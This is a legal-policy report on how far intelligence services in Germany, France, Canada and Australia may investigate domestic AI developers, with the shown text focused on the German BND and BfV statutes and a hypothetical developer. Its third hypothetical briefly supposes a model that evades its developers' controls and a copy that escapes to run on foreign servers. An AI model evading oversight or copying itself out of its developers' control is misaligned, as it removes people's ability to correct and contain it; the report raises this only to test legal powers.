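# Intelligence Services and Domestic AI Developers: The Law in Germany, France, Canada and Australia

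## What a service would need in order to look inside an AI developer

Intelligence services are government agencies that collect information, often in secret, to protect a state and inform its foreign policy. In a democracy, statutes set out why they may collect information, whom they may target, which methods they may use and who must approve beforehand. Legislators wrote most of those statutes with spies, terrorists and foreign governments in mind. A company that trains artificial intelligence is none of these, but what it builds may matter to the state as much as a foreign weapons programme. Germany, France, Canada and Australia all have rules on how far a service may investigate a domestic company, and those rules differ considerably.

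A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. *Intelligence visibility* is a service's lawful ability to learn what such a company has built, is training or is planning, beyond what the company publishes. The definition includes "lawful" because a capable agency could probably break into most companies, and the harder question is whether its own parliament has allowed it to.

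### What published information leaves out

A government can learn quite a lot about an AI developer from outside. It can buy access to a model and test it, read the developer's technical reports, watch whom the company hires and follow its fundraising. Nearly all of this information is about finished products or money. The developer chooses when to release a model, and its staff may use the model for months before anyone else does. The developer may also decide never to release a model because it is dangerous, costs too much to serve to customers, or is worth more as a private tool.

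The gap between a company's public and internal models widens when AI does much of the research. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and then spends six months testing and releasing it. Its newest public model is one generation behind its newest internal one. If AI researchers cut the development interval to two months while release still takes six, the public model is three generations behind. The company might release only every third model, in which case its public release schedule would not change. These numbers are invented, but the public model falls more generations behind whenever the release delay shrinks more slowly than the research cycle. Other outward signs, such as hiring, also become less reliable, because a company whose models write the code and run the experiments can speed up without adding staff.

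Officials can estimate a developer's computing power, or compute, from outside the company, because data centres draw electricity, need building permits and use chips whose sellers keep records. But only insiders know how the company splits that compute between serving customers and training the next model.

Unreleased models are harder to learn about. A service would want to know what they can do, especially in areas such as hacking or biology, who inside the company already uses them, and how well the company guards their weights. Weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. It is harder still to find out how much of the coding, the experiments and the choice of what to try next the company has handed to AI. The developer may not have measured this properly, in which case the service would have no reliable record to collect. A service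 would also want to know about security incidents, such as a break-in, a theft of weights or a model that acted outside the limits its developer had set, but companies have obvious reasons to keep these quiet.

Even so, an intelligence service may not be the right body to find out. A regulator can ask openly, which lets the company contest the demand, whereas a company can't contest an inquiry it doesn't know about. A service's secret files on a developer would hold trade secrets, which would make the files a target for thieves. A government that holds shares in one developer might also be tempted to use what its services learned about a rival. The case for using a service is that open questions work badly on a company that has decided to hide something. The strength of that case depends on how likely a company is to do so, and on whether a regulator with strong powers of inspection could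 catch it anyway.

### The services, and how a company comes into view

All four countries divide intelligence work by where the information is and how an agency gets it. A *domestic security service* investigates threats inside its own country, such as espionage and terrorism. A *foreign intelligence service* collects information about other countries, traditionally through human sources. *Signals intelligence* comes from intercepted communications and from computer systems. Germany and France each have a single agency for both foreign and signals intelligence, while Canada has no separate service for collecting foreign intelligence from human sources.

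| Country | Domestic security | Foreign intelligence | Signals intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV) | Federal Intelligence Service (BND) | BND |
| France | General Directorate for Internal Security (DGSI) | General Directorate for External Security (DGSE) | DGSE |
| Canada | Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) | no separate service | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) |
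| Australia | Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) | Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS) | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) |

The division between foreign and domestic services leaves a gap around AI companies. A foreign intelligence service routinely assesses how far others' technology has advanced, but it focuses on other countries, while the domestic security service looks for threats at home. At first sight, a law-abiding domestic developer therefore falls outside the remit of both.

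A service may collect information about a developer without targeting it. *Targeting* is collection directed at a chosen person or company. If a signals agency enters the email addresses of a developer's executives into its interception system, it is targeting the developer. If the agency is watching a foreign hacking group and finds the developer's files on the group's server, it has collected them incidentally. The law treats the two cases differently even if the files are identical, and usually limits what an agency may keep, use or pass on when it has collected a protected person's information incidentally.

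The line between the two can be abused. An agency could formally target a developer's foreign customer when its real aim is to collect the developer's side of the correspondence. American lawyers call this reverse targeting, and US law forbids it in the country's main programme of foreign surveillance from American soil. Incidental collection is also a poor way to follow a company's progress, because it yields only what another investigation happens to pick up.

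### Four questions to put to a statute

Whether a service may look into a developer comes down to four questions.

A service may collect information only for the aims listed in the purpose clause of its statute. Small differences in the wording of that clause matter. A clause about threats requires a threat, and usually someone who poses it, while one about national interests may require only that such an interest exist.

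*Is the company a protected person?* A protected person is a person or company that a statute bars a service from targeting, or allows it to target only under stricter conditions. Legislators have based this protection on citizenship, place of incorporation and physical presence in the country. The law treats a company as a legal person with its own rights and duties, so a statute might protect the company but not its foreign engineers, or the reverse.

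The legal authority a service needs depends on the method it uses. It needs little to read the trade press or ask employees for a conversation. It needs much more to recruit an employee as a secret source, demand records from a bank or a cloud provider, tap a line or break into a computer, and a statute may allow one agency to use a method that it denies to another. The method also determines what the service can learn. Electricity records reveal something about a developer's compute, but finding out what an unreleased model can do requires a person inside the company or access to its internal systems.

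A court, commission or minister must approve an intrusive method before a service uses it. This approval body checks the request against the statute and cannot add a purpose that the statute lacks. A minister who approves a request may be the same one who wanted the information, which is one reason some countries require approval from a judge or an independent commission.

A service must first establish that the law permits its purpose and that the company's legal protections do not bar the inquiry. If it fails on either point, the methods available to it are irrelevant. But a developer that chooses to talk to a service can tell it nearly anything, subject to its contracts and to privacy law.

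### The developers at stake

The strongest AI models in late 2026 come from US companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None of the four countries has a developer at that level. A government in Berlin or Canberra that wants to know how advanced the best models are will therefore be most interested in foreign companies, which intelligence statutes often protect less than domestic ones. Three of the four countries do have AI developers, some of them large.

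France has Mistral AI, which makes both open and proprietary language models. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded the company in 2023, and it has its headquarters in Paris, according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised it since its founding. Many of its investors are foreign. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics of South Korea. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) also lists among the investors the American venture firm a16z, funds managed by BlackRock, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up, co-led the round. On those figures, the round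 bought at most about a seventh of the company. Foreign investors own more than the shares they bought in this round, because earlier backers, including ASML, which led the previous round, keep their older shares.

Cohere, based in Toronto, sells AI systems to businesses and governments. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, calls it "the largest AI company outside the United States and China". Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, puts its valuation at C$36 billion and counts more than 60 investors, including the American chipmaker Nvidia and Germany's Schwarz Group. The valuation reflects what investors expect to earn and is a poor guide to how capable Cohere's models are.

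The Canadian state is becoming a part-owner as well. On October 29, 2026, the government committed up to C$1.6 billion to Cohere in return for shares, alongside private investors. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) gives the target for the whole round as C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, so Ottawa would hold roughly 4 percent if it paid in full. Under the terms in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the money arrives in stages, and Cohere must keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters and report regularly on its commitments, including jobs and investment in Canada. The published commitments give the government no right to examine unreleased models. As a shareholder, it would learn about data centres and payrolls, which is useful but falls short of the visibility an intelligence service would need.

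Germany's best-known language-model company, Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, may soon belong to the same group. In the autumn it was still releasing models under its own name, including Kolibri, for public administration and industry (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Aleph Alpha*). But on September 16, 2026, Cohere announced that the two companies had signed a merger agreement. The combined company would operate as Cohere, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg. The deal still needed final regulatory approvals then, and no report of its completion had appeared by early December. If it goes through, the company's Toronto headquarters will fall under Canadian intelligence law and its Berlin headquarters under German law.

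Black Forest Labs is German in a looser sense. It makes models that generate images and video, and it works from a main office in Freiburg and from San Francisco. Schwarzwälder Bote's *95 Start-ups in Freiburg* (2026) names it and Prior Labs as Freiburg's two standout AI companies. Its chief executive, Robin Rombach, told leaders at the G7 summit in June that it was a "frontier AI lab" of 90 people that had grown up in both Germany and the United States, according to Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026). American investors co-led the December 2025 funding round that valued it at $3.25 billion, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). It is debatable whether a company that specialises in visual models counts as a frontier AI developer in the same sense as one that makes general-purpose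 models.

Australia has no comparable developer, but its statutes are worth studying. They contain some of the most explicit rules anywhere on when a service may collect information about its own country's nationals, and a developer could set up there at any time.

### An invented company and three requests

These real companies all have foreign shareholders, foreign offices or a foreign merger partner, and each of those facts could change the legal answer. A fair comparison of the four countries needs a company without these complications, so this comparison uses a hypothetical one, Alderbrook. It trains frontier general-purpose models. It is incorporated in the country whose law is being examined, and its offices, data centre and model weights are all there. Its shareholders, directors and employees are citizens who live in that country. No foreign government has leverage over it. Like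 any such company, it has customers abroad, so some of its messages cross the border. It publishes only what the law requires, and it has not invited any intelligence service to look inside it.

Three requests reach the country's intelligence services.

**Request 1** is to find out how far Alderbrook has progressed. The head of government wants to know what the company's unreleased models can do, how much compute its next training run will use and how much of its research is already done by AI. Nobody suspects Alderbrook of a crime, of ties to a foreign power or of building anything unsafe. The government thinks it ought to know. The company itself is the target, and the service would produce a secret assessment for ministers.

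**Request 2** is to investigate foreign theft from Alderbrook. A service has evidence that another state is copying the company's model weights, either by hacking or through a recruited employee. The targets are the foreign state's officers and any insider who helps them, and Alderbrook is the victim. The service may also offer *protective security*, meaning advice and warnings that help a company guard against spying, theft and sabotage. To trace the theft, investigators will probably need to see some of Alderbrook's systems, and they will learn about its models as they do. It is unclear how much they may learn this way, and whether they may pass it on to officials who are interested in AI progress and not in the thief.

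**Request 3** is to investigate Alderbrook itself. An employee tells the authorities, credibly but without documents, that the company is hiding a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, or that has begun to evade its developers' controls. No foreign power is involved, and there is no sign that anyone at Alderbrook wants to hurt people. The managers may be reckless, afraid of losing a lead, or sincerely convinced that they have the problem under control. Concealing the model may not be an offence. If the employee had instead described a plan to sell the model to terrorists, any of the four domestic security services would have a familiar case. Request 3 excludes such a plan so that the danger of the system is the only ground on which a service could act.

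## Germany's foreign intelligence service: the 2020 judgment and the laws that followed

The BND is the German agency that would normally assess how far other countries have advanced in AI. It answers to the Federal Chancellery and works with human sources, interception and hacking. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, has rewritten the BND's governing statute twice. In 2021 it had to replace rules that the Federal Constitutional Court had rejected in 2020, and in November 2026 it passed a much larger reform. The July draft of that reform names artificial intelligence as a field from which threats may come, but in most cases the BND still may not look into German AI laboratories, mainly because of the 2020 judgment.

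### The judgment of 19 May 2020

For years the federal government held that German fundamental rights did not protect foreigners in other countries from the BND. A 2016 law regulated the interception of their messages for the first time, but its drafters kept that assumption. This kind of interception, known as strategic surveillance, does not start with a suspect. The BND copies a stream of traffic from a cable or an internet exchange, often on German soil, and removes the data it is not allowed to see. It then runs search terms over the rest, and analysts read the matches.

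The press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders challenged the law together with several investigative journalists from other countries and a lawyer working in Guatemala. None of them could prove that the BND had read their messages. The court took the case (1 BvR 2835/17) anyway, because people can hardly ever prove that a service has secretly intercepted their messages, and the complainants' contacts made interception likely enough.

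The judges started from Article 1(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which binds all state authority to the fundamental rights and contains no territorial limit. Article 10 protects the secrecy of telecommunications for everyone, whereas some other rights belong only to Germans. The court concluded that a German agency must respect this secrecy wherever the person it listens to is located. It accepted that the protection may be weaker abroad, allowing a service to collect more freely there than at home. Barczak, a professor of public law at the University of Passau, credits the decision with ending a long dispute over whether the law could regulate such surveillance.

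According to the Bundeskanzleramt's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* (2020), the Chancellery's first draft of an amending law, the court found the central sections of the BND Act incompatible with the secrecy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press. The judges did not forbid strategic surveillance, but they gave parliament until the end of 2021 to replace those sections.

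Two of the court's conditions matter for a company, and the first concerns filtering. Germans and people in Germany have stricter protection for their messages, but the BND cannot tell in advance which messages on a cable are theirs. An email between two offices in Munich, for example, may travel through another country. The court therefore required the BND to use automatic filters with the best available technology and to delete by hand any protected messages the filters miss.

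The other condition is independent oversight. People whose communications the BND intercepts abroad almost never find out, so they cannot go to court. To make up for this, the judges demanded a body as independent as a court, with the power to make binding decisions on whether a measure was lawful, and an administrative body that could examine files and samples on its own initiative. The BND could not withhold files from either body by citing a promise of secrecy to a foreign partner.

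The part of the judgment that bears most directly on AI developers defines the BND's purpose. In Germany the states run most of the police and carry the main responsibility for averting dangers. The federation can legislate for the BND only because it has power over foreign affairs. Parliament therefore cannot give the BND a general mandate for internal security, according to paragraphs 127 and 128 of the judgment, which Peter Schantz (2026) quotes in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*. The BND's tasks must matter for foreign and security policy and so have an international dimension. Its primary task is to give the government the knowledge it needs for foreign and defence policy. Parliament may also let it look out for dangers at an early stage, but only those that come from abroad and whose nature and weight mean they could affect Germany's position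 among other states.

A link to another country is therefore not enough. A burglary ring in Hamburg that sells its loot in Rotterdam has a foreign link, but it does not affect Germany's position in the world. A foreign state's programme for stealing industrial secrets probably does affect it.

### What the 2021 Act allows

In response to the judgment, the Bundestag amended the BND Act on 25 March 2021, according to its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes* (2021), and the main provisions took effect at the start of 2022. In the German text kept online by GUARDINT, a research project on surveillance oversight, the purpose clause says that the BND collects and evaluates the information it needs to gain knowledge about foreign countries that is significant for German foreign and security policy. The next sentence deals with information that the BND collects inside Germany for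 this purpose. The clause thus limits what the knowledge can be about, but not where the BND can find it. A BND officer may ask an engineer in Heidelberg what she knows about a laboratory in Hangzhou, but the BND's purpose does not extend to asking about the progress of her own employer's next model.

The Act lets the BND conduct strategic surveillance either to inform the government about political matters abroad, on subjects that the Chancellery assigns, or to detect dangers of international significance early. The first purpose requires no threat, so a chancellor who wants to know how far a Californian or Chinese developer has progressed can assign the question without showing that the developer endangers anyone. This is Request 1 with a foreign company in Alderbrook's place, a case that German law already covers.

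Section 19 of the Act bars the BND from using intercepted traffic to collect the personal data of German citizens, domestic legal persons or anyone staying in Germany. If such data get past the filter, the BND must delete them at once unless there are factual signs that using them can avert a considerable danger to someone's life, health or freedom, or to the security of Germany or of its European and NATO partners. All three categories cover Alderbrook and its staff, since it is a domestic company whose staff are German citizens living in Germany.

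These protections leave a gap for communications between Germany and other countries. A separate statute, the Article 10 Act, has long let the BND search these communications for signs of listed dangers, such as armed attack, terrorism, weapons proliferation and cyberattacks. The Act forbids search terms that deliberately single out a German connection, so the BND cannot search for the email address of Alderbrook's chief scientist. But an analyst may still see an email she sends to Japan if it matches a permitted term.

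The 2021 Act also bans economic espionage, which it defines as collecting data in order to gain competitive advantages. The BND may still report on companies and technology. For example, it may tell the chancellor what a foreign developer's unreleased model can do, but it may not obtain the developer's training methods in order to hand them to a German rival. The ban is harder to apply if a truthful report on foreign progress persuades ministers to subsidise a domestic company, which then competes better. It would probably not apply there, because the BND would have collected the information to advise the government, and the advantage would come from someone else's later decision. This would be much less certain if officials had planned the subsidy from the start and wanted the intelligence to shape it.

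The ban does little to protect Alderbrook, because the ministers who make Request 1 want to understand the company and don't plan to help its competitors. Alderbrook's protection comes from the purpose clause and its status as a domestic company.

The new approval body is the Independent Control Council (*Unabhängiger Kontrollrat*), a federal authority outside the government's chain of command. Parliament's intelligence oversight panel elects the six members of its court-like branch, mostly from among senior federal judges. The council reviews the legality of strategic measures ordered by the BND's leadership before they begin. It also reviews the hacking of foreigners' computers abroad. An administrative branch checks much of the remaining technical surveillance. Neither branch could approve an inquiry into Alderbrook's progress merely because ministers thought it important, since that is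 not a purpose listed in the statute.

### The reform of November 2026

The Interior Ministry published its 707-page draft in July 2026 and, according to Schantz, gave outside organisations ten days to comment. The cabinet adopted a revised bill on 12 August. Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* describes it as a package of a new BND Act, a new act for the domestic security service and, for the first time, a separate statute for the Control Council. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, asked for changes, as the Bundestag's *Bundesrat fordert Änderungen am Nachrichtendienst-Gesetz* (2026) reports. Days before the final vote, the governing parties agreed on nearly 100 pages of amendments. The Bundestag passed the amended bill on 13 November by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to its official record, *Gesetzentwurf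 zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026).

After the Bundestag passes a statute, the Bundesrat must deal with it, the federal president must sign it and it must be published in the Federal Law Gazette before it can take effect. On 7 December the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Darf der BND bald Cyberangriffe durchführen?* (2026) still described the BND's new powers as starting in 2027. Until they do, the BND works under the 2021 Act. The reform's section numbers and thresholds cited below come from the July draft, which the detailed legal commentary is based on. The August and November revisions may have moved or reworded some of them.

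Part of the reform was unavoidable. On 8 October 2024 the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the rules for intercepting messages between Germany and other countries (Mihr, Jung and Härting, 2026, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, a submission for Reporters Without Borders). The court gave parliament until the end of 2026 to repair the rules, but the governing parties went far beyond that. Rath (2026), in *BND und Verfassungsschutz*, describes the main change as a move from gathering information to acting on it. For example, the BND may disable the computers of state hackers who are attacking Germany.

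The July draft keeps the core of the BND's task, which is to gather information about foreign countries that matters for foreign and security policy. It adds the aim of recognising early any threat to "particularly weighty" legal interests. Its non-exhaustive list of these interests includes Germany's ability to act in foreign policy, property of significant value that the public has an interest in preserving, and a person's life, health and freedom.

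The law then grades threats, and a higher grade permits more intrusive methods. A *considerable threat* is one that could impair a weighty interest to a particular degree. A *threat of outstanding importance* requires a greater potential for danger in the individual case, either because the situation has become more acute or because the possible damage is greater. These phrases are hard to tell apart, so the drafters added lists of indicators to guide the BND's officers.

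These indicators include the fields of threat listed in section 3(4), one of which is "disruptive technologies", with artificial intelligence as the example. Section 3(3) lists targets of threats, including the economy, science and the supply of critical technologies. The BDI's *Stellungnahme RefE Gesetz zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026), the submission of Germany's main industry federation, discusses these economic targets under the heading of protecting business. Section 4(5) goes further and covers situations that could endanger Germany's economic structure or the basic structures of its society. The drafters' explanatory notes give developments in AI as an example.

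### Schantz's objection and the government's reasons

Schantz, a lawyer and former senior ministry official, argues that this scheme leaves the BND's responsibilities almost unlimited wherever there is some link to another country. He was not a neutral reviewer, since he wrote at the request of GFF, a civil-rights organisation that had coordinated the 2020 complaint, but his argument rests on the wording of the law. He argues that the list of weighty interests is open, the grades of threat use vague terms, and there are so many indicators that nearly any serious matter satisfies one of them. He uses AI as an example. He grants that it is "without doubt" an important development, but says its appearance on the list does not show that a particular threat matters for foreign and security policy in the sense the court required.

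To justify the reform, the government cited plots against German arms executives and a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig/Halle airport, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026). The article also reports that Germany had prevented a number of planned terrorist attacks only because foreign services supplied the decisive tip, and that the government wants to end this dependence. Nina Warken, the minister in the Chancellery responsible for the BND, told the Bundestag that the BND could not responsibly stand by during an especially serious threat that no other body could avert. She added that the reform also strengthens oversight (Hausding, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, 2026).

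These are good reasons to give the BND better tools against hostile states. They do much less to explain why the lists are so broad, because every example involves a foreign power or an attacker. None of the examples requires a clause that treats a technology as a field of threat regardless of who develops it. A narrower clause, covering a foreign state's use of AI against Germany, would have addressed all the dangers Warken described.

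The drafters can reply that an indicator only helps an officer to grade a threat, and that the officer must still show that a weighty interest is at risk. Schantz himself calls the use of grades workable but objects to the vagueness of the terms. According to the Bundestag's record, the Greens supported the new BND Act and the Control Council's role, although they opposed the part of the reform on domestic security and abstained on the whole package. The party had attacked the government over civil liberties and evidently still found the BND's part acceptable, but its support does not show how the Constitutional Court will read that part.

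Schantz seems to be right about subject matter, since it is hard to think of an important question about AI that the July draft would place outside the BND's interests. But "almost unlimited" is an overstatement if it suggests that the foreign element has gone. The draft still defines the task as gathering information about foreign countries, and the indicators only grade the threats that the BND meets in doing so. Working on a listed technology does not make a German laboratory foreign. A court in doubt about the wording would have to prefer a reading that fits the constitution, which under paragraph 128 of the 2020 judgment means one limited to dangers that threaten from abroad.

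This conclusion depends on someone enforcing the limit. The reform gives the Control Council oversight that had belonged to the federal data protection commissioner, and Schantz regrets the loss of the commissioner's technical expertise. He also criticises the July draft for letting the council supervise only how the BND processes personal data, with no general power to check whether the BND acts lawfully. This could matter a good deal to an AI developer because, while intercepted emails between named engineers contain personal data, a table of benchmark scores, a schedule of training runs or a file of model weights may not. If the BND obtained material without personal data by a method that did not itself need approval, the council might have no power to ask why the BND wanted it.

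### Foreign, cross-border and purely domestic messages

The reform merges the interception rules in the BND Act and the Article 10 Act, and sorts communications into three classes by where their two ends are. The drafters call the cross-border class "qualified domestic communication". A separate rule covers metadata, which shows who communicated with whom and when, but not the content of the message.

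| Class | Example | Rule in the July draft |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | Two engineers at a Chinese developer write to each other | The BND may use the metadata whenever foreign intelligence work requires it |
| Cross-border | Alderbrook's head of research writes to a customer in Japan | The BND may use metadata and content if there is a considerable threat |
| Purely domestic | Two Alderbrook engineers in Berlin write to each other | The BND may not collect the message, subject to exceptions |

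The cross-border class changes most for a developer. The Article 10 Act required the BND to tie its search to one of the listed dangers, so a company had some idea of when its foreign correspondence might be of interest. Schantz objects that the new condition, a considerable threat, draws on indicators that "cover almost everything", so nobody can predict which subjects the BND will search for. AI is now expressly one of them. For example, the BND might investigate a foreign state's plan to build AI-guided weapons by searching cross-border traffic for the technical terms involved. Alderbrook's researchers use the same terms in ordinary letters to customers and collaborators, so the search would bring in some of Alderbrook's mail, even though it would be lawful and aimed at someone else.

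The ban on collecting purely domestic messages also has exceptions. Schantz singles out those for defending against cyberattacks, protecting the person concerned and averting dangers. He notes that the Constitutional Court's decisions so far contain no such exceptions, and that the exceptions move the BND away from foreign intelligence towards police work. The draft also lets the BND keep using some domestic data after making them unrecognisable, including to find communication networks. Schantz considers the risk of re-identification high, because a map of who talks to whom is itself revealing. In a company with a few hundred researchers, the pattern of contacts might be enough to identify the team preparing the next training run.

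The July draft would replace the 2021 Act and lower its cap on strategic surveillance from 30 percent of existing telecommunications networks to 15 percent. But the cap is a share of capacity, and operators build far more capacity than they use. If a line can carry 100 terabits per second and normally carries 12, a 15 percent cap lets the BND copy all of its normal traffic. According to Schantz, even Germany's largest internet exchange usually runs at no more than 15 percent of its capacity. He adds that the percentage applies to all networks together, so the BND could copy the whole of one network and leave others alone. Even a strict cap would do little to protect a particular company, because its email is a minute share of national traffic.

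If someone the BND is already monitoring abroad travels to Germany, the July draft also lets the BND continue monitoring them for 72 hours. If a foreign researcher under surveillance spent two days visiting Alderbrook, the BND could keep monitoring the researcher throughout the visit, and what Alderbrook's staff told the researcher could end up in the BND's file.

### Request 1: Alderbrook's progress

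The BND would have to refuse this request under the 2021 Act. The Act's purpose clause covers knowledge about foreign countries, but ministers want to know about a German company. Even without that limit, the ban on collecting the data of domestic companies and residents would rule out the request. Alderbrook's foreign customers do not change this, because ministers are asking about the company's models and training plans, which are all in Germany.

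Under the reform, someone in the Chancellery could make a better argument, but it would still fail. AI is a listed field of threat, the drafters expect it to affect the structure of the economy, and Alderbrook is building the most advanced AI in the country. Read alone, section 4(5) does not require a foreign actor. But the section grades threats and does not assign tasks. The argument also fails on the facts, since nobody suspects Alderbrook of threatening anything. To treat an ordinary company's technical success as a considerable threat to Germany, the BND would have to read the term even more broadly than Schantz fears.

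The BND could still assess the foreign competition in detail and leave the government to compare the result with whatever Alderbrook chose to tell it. It may also learn a little about the company from vulnerability reports. The July draft obliges the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the civilian cybersecurity agency, to pass software vulnerabilities to the BND without waiting for a request, including flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. If Alderbrook's unreleased model were finding many such flaws and the company reported them to the BSI, the BND could infer a good deal about the model's hacking ability without targeting the company. Schantz worries that the rule will make people less willing to report flaws.

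The draft also contains special rules for when the country is close to war. If the government finds that a formal state of tension or defence is imminent, and parliament's intelligence oversight panel agrees by simple majority, important safeguards no longer apply and the state can require companies to give support. This might in some circumstances include technical help from an AI developer. Schantz considers the rules unconstitutional, because the Basic Law provides no basis for such an intermediate state and the powers it unlocks are broad and vague. He also objects that the government need not publish its decision, which rules out public debate about it. In ordinary times, ministers cannot use these rules to get information about Alderbrook.

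### Request 2: foreign theft

If a foreign state steals model weights from a German company, the BND has a clear task, because the theft is a danger from abroad and concerns relations between states. Under the 2021 Act, the BND may intercept the communications of that state's officers abroad and, with the Control Council's approval, break into their computers. The BfV and the police deal with any employee in Germany who helps those officers.

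If the BND found the stolen weights on a foreign server, it would have one of the most informative things Alderbrook owns. Investigators might well need to run and test the copy to confirm that it was genuine. But if they used the results to write a report on Alderbrook's progress, they would be using the material for Request 1, which they could not have pursued directly. Under German constitutional law, the test for reusing personal data is generally whether the state could have collected the data afresh for the new purpose, which it could not have done here. It is less clear whether that test also applies to a file of numbers that identifies nobody, and a lawyer for the BND could reasonably argue that it does not.

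The reform would let the BND delete data that attackers had taken, so it could try to destroy the stolen weights. The July draft does not require it to make a backup or consult the victim. Deletion helps only if no second copy exists. The BND could also block or redirect traffic and disable the attacking system if the danger were imminent. Großwald describes a broader power, under which the BND may disable the infrastructure of hackers working for a state if the Control Council approves.

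Section 36(1) of the July draft comes closest to giving the BND access to a German AI laboratory's systems. To trace a cyberattack, the BND could secretly enter the victim's system and copy parts of it if asking the provider openly would defeat the investigation, for instance because an insider helping the attacker would hear of the inquiry. Schantz finds it hard to understand why the state should break into a victim's system when it could help to secure it. He also points out that the draft requires no advance approval by the Control Council and contains no special rules for the data of the many other people affected.

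It is uncertain whether this power would apply to Alderbrook. The power depends on the duty to answer the BND's questions, which applies to providers that make computer systems available to the public, such as telecommunications and cloud companies. A developer that lets customers run its models on its servers arguably does this, but one that trains models on a closed cluster and only sells finished software probably does not. Many frontier developers both train models and host them for customers, often on connected machines. If section 36(1) did apply, BND investigators could lawfully and secretly copy parts of a German AI developer's systems because someone had stolen from the company. Their purpose would still be to find the thief, and nothing in the provision authorises them to use what they see for a general report on AI.

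### Request 3: a hidden dangerous model

The employee's warning describes a grave danger, but the danger arises in Germany from the conduct of a German company. Under the 2021 Act, the BND has no task here and may not collect the messages of the people it would need to monitor. If it already had a relevant message by chance, it could keep the message under the exception for considerable danger to life and alert the responsible authorities.

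The reform makes this case harder than Request 1. Human life is now one of the weighty interests, AI is a listed field, and the domestic ban has an exception for averting dangers. A model that helps amateurs make biological weapons could kill people in several countries, and would certainly affect Germany's standing if it came from a German company. An official could therefore make a respectable argument for BND involvement.

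The court's wording is still an obstacle. Paragraph 128 allows early warning of dangers that come from abroad, whereas this one would come from Germany and threaten other countries. The exceptions to the domestic ban are also narrower than they first seem. They determine what the BND may collect from domestic traffic during its strategic surveillance, but they do not authorise it to open an inquiry into a domestic company. Averting the danger would be a job for the police, as the court insisted in 2020.

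The BND would face the same obstacle if it wanted to hack Alderbrook, although the July draft weakens another protection. The draft requires a sufficiently concrete danger before a covert search of a German's or resident's computer, but only if it is the person's own private computer. Much of an AI developer's important information is on work computers. Schantz argues that the constitution does not permit this distinction, because protection depends on whether people control a system's use themselves, and many also keep private matters on their work computers. The BND would still need a lawful task, but once it had one, the lower threshold would make the search easier.

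If the model had escaped its developers' control and a copy were running on rented servers in another country, the BND could investigate those servers, because the information would then concern events abroad and the danger might reach Germany. It could try to find out what the copy was doing and who owned the machines. Its remit would still not cover the laboratory where the model began or what Alderbrook's managers had known.

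## Germany's domestic security service and the duties of companies

The BND may not investigate German AI laboratories because its task is to inform the government about foreign countries. The BfV, the domestic security service, works inside Germany under the Interior Ministry and may investigate German citizens and companies. The reform of November 2026 gives it many new ways to do so. But it may investigate only when there is a particular kind of threat, and training a powerful model does not count as one.

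### What the BfV may investigate

Until the reform takes effect, the BfV works under the *Gesetz über die Zusammenarbeit des Bundes und der Länder* (1990). Section 1 sets the purpose of protecting the free democratic basic order and the existence and security of the federation and its states. The free democratic basic order is the core of the constitution, namely human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

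The BfV may collect information about *endeavours* against this order, which the Act defines as politically motivated conduct with a definite aim. This is the legal basis for its work on extremism. It may also investigate espionage and other activity on behalf of a foreign power that endangers security. Every item on the list is a kind of hostile conduct rather than a subject such as the economy or technology. Ministers therefore cannot assign the BfV to follow progress in AI, whereas the Chancellery can assign the BND to follow a developer in California.

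According to Görlitz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, the July draft of the reform uses "threat" as the general term for anti-constitutional endeavours, intelligence activities, activities that endanger security, and a less familiar class of "function-endangering" activities. Görlitz is a lawyer at GFF, which also commissioned Schantz's opinion on the BND.

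In November the governing parties added organised crime to the BfV's remit. Leisegang and Biselli (2026) report in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* that the BfV may look into biker gangs, mafia groups and drug rings if there are signs that they support anti-constitutional endeavours. The signs need not be very specific, because the explanatory notes let the BfV rely on its experience of how such support usually works. This extends the remit considerably, but it brings law-abiding companies no closer to falling within it.

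A company's political aims could bring it within the BfV's remit. If Alderbrook's managers planned to rig an election with their model, or to place themselves beyond the reach of the courts, the BfV could treat the plan as an endeavour against the democratic order. But Görlitz cites the Constitutional Court's view that a group does not become a considerable concern merely by seeking wide influence over society. An AI developer that hopes to transform the economy and lobbies hard for the laws it wants is therefore still outside the BfV's remit.

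### The separation of police and intelligence

Under Germany's separation rule (*Trennungsgebot*), the domestic security service (BfV) collects information, while the police search homes, seize property and arrest people. The rule is a response to the Gestapo, which had combined secret surveillance with police force. In 1949 the Western Allies allowed the future federal government to set up an office to collect information on subversion, on condition that the office had no police authority. If the BfV sees a spy copying an AI model, it has to call the police to stop him.

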